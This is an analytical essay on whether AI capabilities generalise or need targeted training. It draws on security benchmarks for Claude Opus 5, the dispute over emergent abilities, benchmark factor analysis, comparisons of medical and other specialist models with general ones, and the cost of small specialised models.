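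Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, and Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose steeply after its release, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software on which the maintainers had already used several AI tools.

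Epoch AI does not address where the skills came from. An older dispute about language models gives a reason to doubt that a jump in only one skill means the skill was trained in separately, even though general improvement might be expected to raise all skills together.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller language models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected many tasks on which scores stayed close to chance as models grew, then rose steeply. Some researchers took this as a sign that further abilities might appear without warning.

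Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and that it scores only if every step is right. Its chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}$$

On a task with 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time. The model's skill at each step has improved smoothly, but someone who counts only completed tasks sees an ability appear where there was almost none. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that gave partial credit, many of the sudden jumps became smooth curves.

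The results from the AI Security Institute fit this pattern. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack and never finished it. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times. Most tests also score exploits as all-or-nothing, so a moderate improvement in programming and persistence could greatly increase the number of working exploits. The size of the jump is therefore weak evidence of special training.

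The dispute about emergence was over whether abilities arrive suddenly and whether their arrival can be predicted, which is separate from whether anyone intended them. Developers can plan for an ability that then appears suddenly, or see an unwanted one grow slowly and predictably over several generations of models.

### What happened when Anthropic left security out of the training

Later models are a better test than Mythos Preview because Anthropic made a stronger statement about how it trained them. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) says that Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on security tasks, as it had with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It says Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks because it had become more capable in general.

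Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the model with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The last column below gives Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 as a share of Mythos 5's gain over Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs in which it found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Complete exploits for those programs | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
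| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Simulated multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, but not at exploiting them. One explanation is that programmers constantly read code to see what might go wrong, but few ever write an exploit, so a model trained on ordinary programming has fewer examples of exploits to learn from. Even so, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits on a benchmark where Opus 4.8 produced two, and Anthropic says it gave neither model security training.

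The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The model finished the 32-step simulation in eight of ten attempts. This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's own results, but the institute's simulated networks contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so getting through them depends more on planning and persistence than on writing new exploits. A general model can learn to plan and persist from other long tasks.

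Opus 5 is the best evidence in this section that an ability can arrive against a developer's wishes, with three caveats. First, Anthropic hasn't said exactly what it counted as a security task. Second, ordinary programming exercises include finding and repairing errors, some of which are security flaws. Third, Anthropic trained the model partly on data written by other models, and if some of those were good at security, they may have passed on useful habits even in text about other subjects.

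The comparison with Mythos 5 also can't show how much the missing training mattered. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes part of the gap to that training but suspects that model size matters too. Anthropic has not said that it trained Mythos 5 on security, so the gap might have little to do with training data.

Finally, the ability came from a closely related one. Opus 5 had been trained on a lot of programming, and it became better at a specialised kind of programming. That is a problem for a developer who wants a programming assistant that is useless to attackers, but it gives no reason to expect a security tool to learn medicine.

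A model's general ability also matters a great deal. Anthropic similarly said that Claude Sonnet 5's security skills probably came from general ability and not from targeted training. But Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the simulated operations. Models without targeted security training have thus ranged from almost no security skill to a high level of it.

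While training Opus 4.7, an earlier model, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing its security skills. A company would have little reason to try this if such skills appeared only when it trained for them.

#### A model that was trained to find flaws

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it has announced when it began training for this skill. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes that programming model, released in February 2026, as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The model scored 77.6% on a set of security challenges, up from 67.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

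The new training may not explain the ten-point rise. GPT-5.3-Codex also improved by 13 points on a test of command-line work and by 26 points on a test of using a computer through its screen. Since it improved by more on these tests outside security, it might well have improved in security without the special training. We can't tell from a published score whether a developer aimed for it, even when the developer says it did.

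OpenAI's general programming models were useful for security research before the company trained them for it. According to OpenAI, a security engineer was using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other programming agents to study a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building web pages, when he found three new ones. His first simple requests failed, and he had to direct the model through many prompts.

### Why laboratories buy practice tasks

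AI companies spend a lot on training models for specific abilities, which is strange if abilities often arrive unasked. They buy thousands of training environments, which are simulated workplaces or computer programs where a model practises a task and is rewarded for doing it well. One environment might teach a model to fill in spreadsheets and another to book flights on a copy of a travel website.

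In late 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that the companies' spending on teaching models individual programs was a sign that models still generalise poorly. People don't have to practise with every piece of software in advance, because they can learn it on the job. If models could do the same, or soon would, he argued, there would be little point in teaching them each program beforehand.

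Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel at about the same time that models generalise far worse than people. He suggested that this might explain why they do so well on tests yet make elementary mistakes in real work. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career, because they must have had more general talent. This is close to Chollet's argument that skill produced by enormous amounts of practice is poor evidence of general ability.

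Matthew Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize, a start-up that builds such environments, drew a more hopeful conclusion in 2025. They compared RL at the time to language models before GPT-3, when developers usually fine-tuned a separate model for each task. GPT-3's larger and more varied training data made much of that fine-tuning unnecessary, and they expected training in enough different environments to do the same for RL. Mechanize would profit if companies believed this, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

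The two sides disagree less than it seems about the strong claim. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, somebody must first build a huge variety of environments and train a model in all of them. The resulting model would be able to do tasks nobody had prepared it for, but it would be broad because its developers had chosen to train it in so many environments. Their forecast gives no reason to think that training in one environment would have the same effect.

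Patel's inference from spending is also weaker than it looks. A company might buy a spreadsheet environment because its model can't use spreadsheets at all, or because it succeeds 80% of the time and customers want 98%. In the second case, the model already has the ability, and the company is paying to make it more reliable. Companies may also prefer to buy an improvement now, even if they expect a later model to make it unnecessary. The spending shows that transfer doesn't yet give customers everything they want, but there could still be quite a lot of it.

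Sutskever's comparison is about how much practice a learner needs. A model can need far more practice than a person and still become broader than any person. It can practise for thousands of years of simulated time, and a company can copy the result as often as it likes. To tell whether a system will become general, we need to know how far its skills extend beyond its training, however long that training took.

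#### What results from 2026 add

In the earlier experiments, training usually helped agents with unfamiliar work, but much less than with work they had practised, so the results support neither extreme. DeepSeek's success with a varied set of artificial tasks fits the forecast by Barnett and colleagues that variety is what matters.

Opus 5, a more capable model, adds some evidence. According to Anthropic, at release it scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of problems meant to be new to the system. In another test, it had to write code to rebuild a machine part from a drawing, but Anthropic gave it no way to look at the drawing. It wrote an image-processing program to recover the shapes from the raw pixels, then rebuilt the part. No competing model managed this in five attempts.

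In the second example, a model combines skills to get around an obstacle, which Patel thought models did too rarely. But Anthropic chose the example for an announcement, so we can't infer from it how often Opus 5 does such things. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed which training environments it used, and without that list we can't tell how far the model went beyond its training.

Researchers could test the Mechanize forecast directly by training copies of one model in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, leaving the same kinds of work out of every set. If success at the omitted work rose steadily with the number of environments, Barnett and colleagues would probably be right. If it levelled off early, companies would have to keep paying to train each skill separately. The large developers are best placed to run this experiment, but they have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

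### One factor behind most benchmark scores

People who think abilities come as a package often point out that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects seem unrelated. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

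Psychologists found a similar pattern in people's test scores over a century ago and attributed it to a general factor, which they called $g$. A common way of looking for such a factor is principal component analysis. One starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each of $k$ benchmarks, and rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of a model's scores

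$$F_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j^2 = 1$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are those that make $F_i$ vary as much as possible between models. Its variance is $\lambda_1$, the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between benchmarks, and it explains a share $\lambda_1/k$ of all the variation in scores.

If every pair of benchmarks had the same positive correlation $r$, this share would be

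$$\frac{\lambda_1}{k} = r + \frac{1-r}{k}$$

For 17 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73, one factor would explain about 75% of the variation. So a study's finding that one factor explains three-quarters of the variation mostly restates that the benchmarks are highly correlated. The formula also shows that the factor looks larger when there are fewer benchmarks. With only five, it would explain 20% of the variation even if the scores were unrelated.

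Studies of language models usually find that a single factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that it explained about 80% of the variation among publicly available models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and found 75%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a recent set of frontier models. The factor's eigenvalue in that study was 9.53, while random data of the same shape would rarely exceed 1.79, and no other factor stood out from chance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives the highest figure, 90%, but from only five benchmarks and 19 models.

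#### Why a general factor is weak evidence of transfer

In a hypothetical case, three companies each train a model on ten subjects, and training in one subject has no effect on any other. The first company spends £1 million on each subject, the second £2 million and the third £3 million. The third company's model will rank first in every subject, the second company's second and the first company's last, so one factor will explain nearly all the variation in scores. But if the third company had left out law, its model would have no ability in law.

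If the companies instead trained their models only on programming and all the other abilities followed from it, the table of scores could be exactly the same. The general factor would then measure an ability that spreads from one subject to the others, rather than how much each company spent, as in the first case. No analysis of the correlations can distinguish these cases, because they differ only in what would have happened if a company had trained its model differently. Anthropic's decision to leave security out of Opus 5's training, despite its complications, is more informative on this point than a table of hundreds of models.

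Real companies are somewhere between these cases, but there are good reasons to think the first accounts for much of the correlation. Large developers train their models on nearly everything people will pay for, and those with more money and computing power can do more training of every kind. They also know which benchmarks their customers look at.

Epoch AI warns that correlations are also higher when benchmarks cover models from a long period, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A sample of people ranging from toddlers to adults would likewise produce a very large general factor, because the adults would be better at everything. This is one reason not to conclude that models have more general intelligence than people, for whom *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance.

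The number of factors also depends on which models and tests a researcher chooses. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that of two studies from 2023, one found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other found only one. It argues that a trustworthy answer would need tests covering all the relevant kinds of ability, which psychologists took decades to assemble for people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge. That estimate may rest on very few models, but it suggests that a high average correlation can hide pairs of abilities that are barely related.

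Besides the main factor, benchmark scores may slightly reflect what each developer chose to work on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, much smaller component that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and maths. Epoch AI named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which fitted that description at the time. If abilities always came together, a developer's models would not have their own profile of strengths and weaknesses.

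## General models against specialised ones on the specialists' own tasks

Researchers can test part of sub-claim (b), that general systems replace narrow ones, by giving both kinds of system the same professional task and seeing which does it better. Even when the general model wins, its breadth may not be the reason:

1. What the model learned from other subjects may help with this one.
2. The model may simply be larger, or its developer may have spent far more computing power on training it.
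3. The model may be newer, with the benefit of training methods that the specialist's developers did not have.

A buyer may not care which of these is true, but only the first would make generality itself an advantage. Under the other two, a specialised model of the same size and age might do just as well.

### Medicine: two studies, opposite results

In June 2026, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, beat two clinical tools. The tools were OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI, which belongs to a long-established medical reference service. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini got 97.4% of US licensing-exam questions right,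 against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the row the study caused. Both sets of questions are public, so the general models may have been trained on the answers, and a panel of three AI models graded the responses. After the journal's reviewers objected, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and three physicians graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved in the study, found this the most convincing part of it, but thought this sort of grading favours fluent, conversational models.

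OpenEvidence accused the researchers of a conflict of interest, because they had once asked for access to its system to build their own tool and the company had refused. The researchers stand by their results and say they made the disclosures the journal requires. Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati also published a reply arguing that the benchmarks were too limited to support so broad a conclusion.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. They took 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence and put them to that tool and to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Physicians in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers side by side and judged which was better for accuracy and four other qualities. Each system's score is its win difference,

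$$\Delta = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

which runs from −100% to 100%. Ties count as neither wins nor losses, and they were common. Physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, which leaves about 40% tied. The table gives the win differences for accuracy, in per cent.

| Comparisons counted | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
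|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Physicians without an OpenEvidence account | 22.6 | −16.2 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
| Only those where the system's own answer was shorter | 17.2 | −23.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 |
| Questions from HealthBench | 14.1 | −8.0 | −9.1 | −2.9 |
| Only "much better" counted as a win | 9.6 | −12.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

OpenEvidence also came first on the other four qualities, with its largest lead in source quality. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, and OpenEvidence's were usually longer than GPT-5.5's, but OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter.

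Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. But the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the participants. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the survey.

The source of the questions is probably a bigger problem than the funding, because each study took its questions from users of the kind of system that did better in it. Doctors presumably bring OpenEvidence the sort of question it answers well. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both kinds of system, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a foundation model. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU researchers drew their real questions from an institution's own version of ChatGPT.

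This can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench and still got different results. They used different versions of the models and different grading methods. HealthBench normally scores each answer against a checklist, whereas Feng and colleagues asked specialists to choose between two answers. The NYU study's use of a panel of AI graders is a less likely cause than it seems. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs as the physicians, the models generally picked the same winner, although GPT-5.5 noticeably favoured its own answers.

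Even if Feng and colleagues are right that OpenEvidence outperforms general models, their result is better evidence for specialised products than for specialised models. They compared a finished product, which has references and a layout designed for clinicians, with general models that had web search but hardly any instructions about clinical work. They credit OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. A hospital could do some of that work on top of a general model, and many hospitals are already introducing chatbots of this kind.

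#### Other medical tests

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models and two medical systems, OpenEvidence and the Chinese model Baichuan-M4. Every system answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines correctly. Such questions no longer separate good systems from each other, which is a reason to give little weight to licensing exams as well.

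The other questions were harder. Physicians had divided each ideal answer into separate points, and a system scored the share of points it covered, or zero if it made a dangerous error. The two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 (0.563) and OpenEvidence (0.449), came first and second overall, but the general model Kimi-K3 scored 0.446. OpenEvidence ranked first at interpreting real laboratory reports but seventh on short cases that stated the problem. All the questions were in Chinese and many points required a Chinese guideline, which may have helped Baichuan-M4. Zhao and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about medical systems in general because they reached OpenEvidence through its website and most of the others through programming interfaces.

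Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, dealt with leaked answers by collecting new cases every week from online medical communities. They tested 38 models. GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%. Yan and colleagues conclude that general models consistently outperform medical ones, and they suggest scale as the reason, but Baichuan-M3 beat Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0%). The only models that beat it were Grok-4.1 and models in OpenAI's GPT series. The grader was also an OpenAI model, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of physicians (a correlation of 0.54).

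A small specialist can still do well for its size. On LiveMedBench, Google's MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, about the same as the general Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.4%). *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on text from clinical practice. Medical models as a group had no advantage over general ones, but MedGemma came 14th, ahead of general models with 70 and 80 billion parameters.

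Smaller studies have also ranked specialised models first or joint first. In *GastroGPT*, experts gave a model customised for gastroenterology 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, against 5.6 to 7.8 for general models. The study was a proof of concept, and the model's developers ran the comparison. *Battle of the Bots* ranks 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, tied for first with Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant, and two other general models scored nearly as high.

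### Science, biology and education

In *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts in chemistry, biology and materials science wrote 1,116 questions about experimental results, such as spectra, microscope images and X-ray patterns. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model scored 29.0%.

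All four science models came from one family, Intern-S, because few other science models could process images well enough to take part. The study therefore compares one family with models from most of the industry's leading developers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate the effects of specialisation from those of size or training.

Their error analysis gives some support to breadth as an explanation. The most common error, about a third of the total in a typical model, was reading a figure imprecisely, for example taking the wrong value from a curve. Graphs appear in economics and engineering as well as in chemistry, so a model can practise reading them on material from many subjects. A developer who trained a model mainly on chemistry texts could easily neglect this skill.

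One of the four science models, Intern-S1-Pro, was instead the general model in a biology comparison. It has about a trillion parameters and covers many sciences, while the model it was compared with, Biology-Instruction, is far smaller and covers only biology. Both were trained on the same biological data. On one protein task, Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and Biology-Instruction scored 2.57.

The biological data were the same, so something else must have caused the difference. The smaller model's score of 2.57 suggests that it had learned almost nothing about the task, much like the networks that Michaud and colleagues trained only on the hardest parity problem. Training in other sciences may have given Intern-S1-Pro some of the component skills, but its larger size could explain the result just as well, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. "Specialised" is also a relative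 term, since the same model was the specialist in one test and the generalist in the other.

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general models with two built for education, InnoSpark-235B and a variant with additional safety training. It tested them on practical teaching, such as planning lessons and tutoring a simulated pupil over several turns, and on judging what would best help a pupil. Neither education model came first in either area.

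However, the practical part contained only 45 tasks. On the questions of judgment, all nine models tended to choose the same wrong option, an attractive style of teaching rather than one that served the stated aim, so the scores hardly distinguished them. Jiang and colleagues found that training for education made little difference compared with the gaps in general ability between models. They leave open whether such training can keep up as general models improve.

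The requirements of teaching can also conflict. Across the nine models, those that scored higher for safety tended to score lower for practical teaching (a correlation of −0.83). A school that wants both may not get them from a model specialised for education.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, the general models overtook the best-known specialists within about 18 months. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, nearly as many as an average gold medallist. Its symbolic program worked out everything that followed from the facts in a diagram, and when that wasn't enough to solve the problem, its language model suggested a new point or line to add. DeepMind had trained the language model from scratch on about 100 million artificial geometry examples.

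At the 2024 olympiad, a second version of AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in all.

A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit. Unlike AlphaGeometry, such models can also discuss the law or write programs.

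Breadth alone does not explain the general models' success. They were a year newer, and DeepMind had given its version of Gemini extra training in proving theorems, a collection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Specialised systems had also improved. Aristotle, a formal-proof system from the start-up Harmonic, solved five of the six problems in 2025, as many as each of the two general models.

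Developers had used general models to build the specialised systems of 2024, as Waymo did for its simulated driving scenes. DeepMind based AlphaGeometry 2's language model on Gemini, and used another version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into formal language for AlphaProof to practise on.

### Breadth, size or newer training?

BloombergGPT is an early case in which all three explanations apply. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained this 50-billion-parameter model in 2023 on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Within months, Xianzhi Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT's published scores on most of the financial tests they compared. GPT-4 was broader, newer and almost certainly much larger, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

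A better method is to compare a specialised model with the general model its developers started from. Both have the same size and pre-training, so any difference comes from the specialisation. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports a similar comparison. ClinicalCamel-70B, a version of LLaMA-2-70B fine-tuned on medical data, beat the original on every test of clinical reasoning. Medical models with 7 and 13 billion parameters also beat LLaMA-2 models of the same size, but GPT-4 beat them all.

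Comparisons between models of equal size are not always fair. In the same benchmark, the medical model BioMistral beat LLaMA-2-7B, which also has 7 billion parameters, on 16 of 17 tests. But BioMistral began as Mistral 7B, a newer and stronger general model than LLaMA-2-7B, so some of its lead must predate its training on medical papers.

Daniel Jeong and colleagues made a stricter comparison in 2024. They compared each medical model with the model it was trained from and chose the best prompt for each separately, since a prompt that suits one can make the other perform worse. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical model was significantly better in only 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no significant difference in the rest. Much of the benefit that earlier researchers saw may therefore have come from prompts that suited the medical models.

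Specialisation can still improve a model when a developer does it well. Google reported in 2025 that MedGemma 27B answered about 88% of licensing-exam questions correctly, against about 75% for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it started from. These are Google's own figures, for the kind of test on which preparation helps most, but they are consistent with MedGemma's good results for its size on *BRIDGE*.

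These comparisons suggest that medical training sometimes helps and often makes little difference. Where it helps, a general model that beats the specialist must have some other advantage, most likely its size or newer training. But the comparisons can't measure the value of breadth, because both models in each pair began with the same broad pre-training.

Measuring that would require a model trained only on medical data. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) comes closest, with models of 345 million parameters whose pre-training included clinical notes. On the tasks tested, these models easily beat general models that had only examples in a prompt, after fine-tuning on even small amounts of labelled data. Pre-training on clinical notes also let smaller models match or beat much larger ones trained on general text.

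We would expect this from Dalla Riva's theorem, in which a perfect generalist equals the best specialist on the specialist's own task but never beats it. Breadth can give a model an advantage only if it makes the task easier to learn, as it did with parity and may have done on the protein task. The medical evidence from 2023 and 2024 shows little sign of this effect. Today's largest models might show it, but nobody seems to have trained an equally large model on medicine alone for comparison.

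The explanation may make little practical difference to a company that sells a specialised model. The largest developers put most of their money into general models and release new ones every few months, so a general model will often be bigger and newer than a specialised one. The company can respond by starting again from the latest general model, as Google did with Gemma. Its product can then stay specialised in use, but the underlying model will be about as broad as its rivals.

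### Where specialists still win

Specialised systems keep their clearest advantage in tasks whose inputs or outputs are not ordinary language. A chess engine beats any chatbot at chess, and AlphaFold's successors predict molecular structures that a language model cannot work out by generating text. A general model can call on such a program, but the specialised program still does the task. Sub-claim (d) addresses whether a collection of such parts amounts to a general system.

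Specialised systems have also done well where a task needs a precise form of output and developers have many labelled examples. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 71.3 at finding the names of diseases in medical papers, while the best specialised system scored 90.0. (F1 combines the share of diseases found with the share of answers that are right.) Current general models are much better than GPT-4, so the gap may have narrowed since 2024. A small model may also be far cheaper to run for such a task.

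Some specialists have data that developers of general models can't get. Hospitals hold millions of clinical notes that privacy rules keep off the internet. A model trained on these notes may repeat details about patients, and *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* warns against releasing such models to the public without checking for this. A hospital can still train one for its own use.

Finally, doctors use OpenEvidence for quick, sourced answers. Its lead in the study by Feng and colleagues was largest when physicians could see the citations, reaching 59.3% for the quality of sources. This advantage is less secure than one based on private data, because it comes largely from good engineering, which a general developer could copy if it thought the market was worth the effort.

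## What one general model costs against many narrow ones

The economic case for general models is that a developer pays for training once, however many people use the result. A company that builds a separate model for each task has to collect data for, train, test and maintain each one. A specialised model can still win customers if it costs less than a general one, even if it is no more accurate.

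Suppose that training a general model costs $F$, adapting it to one task costs $A$, and building a narrow model for one task from scratch costs $B$. For $n$ tasks, the general model is the cheaper choice when

$$F + nA < nB, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{F}{B-A}$$

Suppose a general model costs $500 million, plus $100,000 to adapt it to each task, while each narrow model costs $2 million. These figures are invented but plausible, and with them the general model becomes cheaper only at 264 tasks. A company with a single task would never train a general model for it. The developer must plan for hundreds of uses or expect to sell the model to people who have them. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that foundation models take so many resources to build that developers can justify the expense only by using them repeatedly.

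Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, describe a trend they call homogenization, in which many applications come to depend on a few models. By then, almost all the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a handful of foundation models, such as Google's BERT and T5. The paper traces homogenization through three stages. Machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share a network design, and foundation models let them share a trained network. DeepMind's board-game programs had reached only the second stage, since each game still needed its own network. An improvement to a shared network can benefit every product built on it, but every product may also inherit the network's defects.

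### When a specialised model pays for itself

Most companies that want a model today don't have to pay for $F$, because other companies have already trained general models and charge for them by the token. A specialised model then pays for itself if

$$N s > B + L$$

where $N$ is the number of queries it will answer, $s$ is the saving on each query, $B$ is the cost of building and maintaining it, and $L$ is the value lost if it is less accurate than the general model.

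If a specialised model is as accurate as a general one, costs $2 million to build and saves $0.004 per query, it breaks even after 500 million queries. That is about 1.4 million a day for a year, which is plausible for a search engine or a large bank but not for most companies.

The loss from lower accuracy usually grows with use. If the specialised model makes $e$ extra mistakes per query and each costs $v$, then $L = Nev$, and the rule becomes

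$$N > \frac{B}{s - ev}$$

If the specialised model makes one extra mistake per thousand queries and each mistake costs $1, the net saving falls to $0.003 per query and the model needs 667 million queries to break even. If each mistake costs $4 or more, it never breaks even. A specialised model that makes fewer mistakes than the general one breaks even sooner, and may be worth building even if it saves nothing on running costs.

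The saving also depends on which general model the company would otherwise use. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) lists September 2026 prices, which can be used to calculate the cost of a query with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. The table assumes the specialised model costs as much to run as Qwen 3.8 Flash, the cheapest model listed, at about $0.00024 per query.

| General model used instead | Its cost per query (US dollars) | Queries needed to recover 2 million dollars |
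|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.01000 | 205 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.00400 | 532 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.00055 | 6.5 billion |

A specialised model has to compete with the cheapest general model that is good enough. If Flash-Lite could do the same job, a company that compares its planned specialised model with Opus 5 will find the project much more attractive than it is.

### The argument for small models

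Belcak and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They work for NVIDIA, which sells chips for running models of every size and makes several of the small models and software they cite. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, a definition that in 2025 covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

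Belcak and colleagues' argument is about agents, which often call a language model many times to finish one job. Most of these calls are repetitive, such as working out what a user wants or filling in a request to a software tool. The agent's developer writes long instructions to restrict a large model to these few tasks, so a small model fine-tuned for them should be enough. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. A small model trained on a single output format may also be less likely to produce an answer that the surrounding software can't read. They would still use large models for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

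They also describe a cheap way to build such specialists. A developer records an agent's calls to a large model, removes private data, sorts the calls into recurring tasks and fine-tunes a small model for each. They suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb, and say that the fine-tuning itself takes only a few hours on graphics chips (GPUs). The lower cost of building a specialist changes the calculation more than the lower running costs do. If the whole job cost $20,000 instead of $2 million, a saving of $0.004 per query would cover that cost after 5 million queries. Even compared with Flash-Lite, the savings would cover it after 65 million queries.

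Belcak and colleagues are less convincing on how many calls small models could take over. They estimated that suitable specialist models could handle 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, all open-source agents, but they didn't test these estimates by replacing any calls. They give more direct evidence when they report that a Salesforce model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools, though those two models are now old.

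#### Keeping the machines busy

One objection is that large providers have economies of scale, because they combine requests from thousands of customers and their machines are rarely idle. One company's specialised model may get few requests at night, and the company also has to pay people to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that the objection is valid and say "the jury is still out" on whether it outweighs the savings from a smaller model.

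*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) compares renting a server with one GPU, at about $2,241 a month, with paying a provider per token. If the provider charges $0.60 per million tokens, the server has to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to be cheaper. At $0.15 per million, it has to process 14.9 billion. Both figures are well above what the server could manage. Renting more servers would not help, because the rent would rise along with the output. A company would have to process more tokens on each GPU or find a cheaper one.

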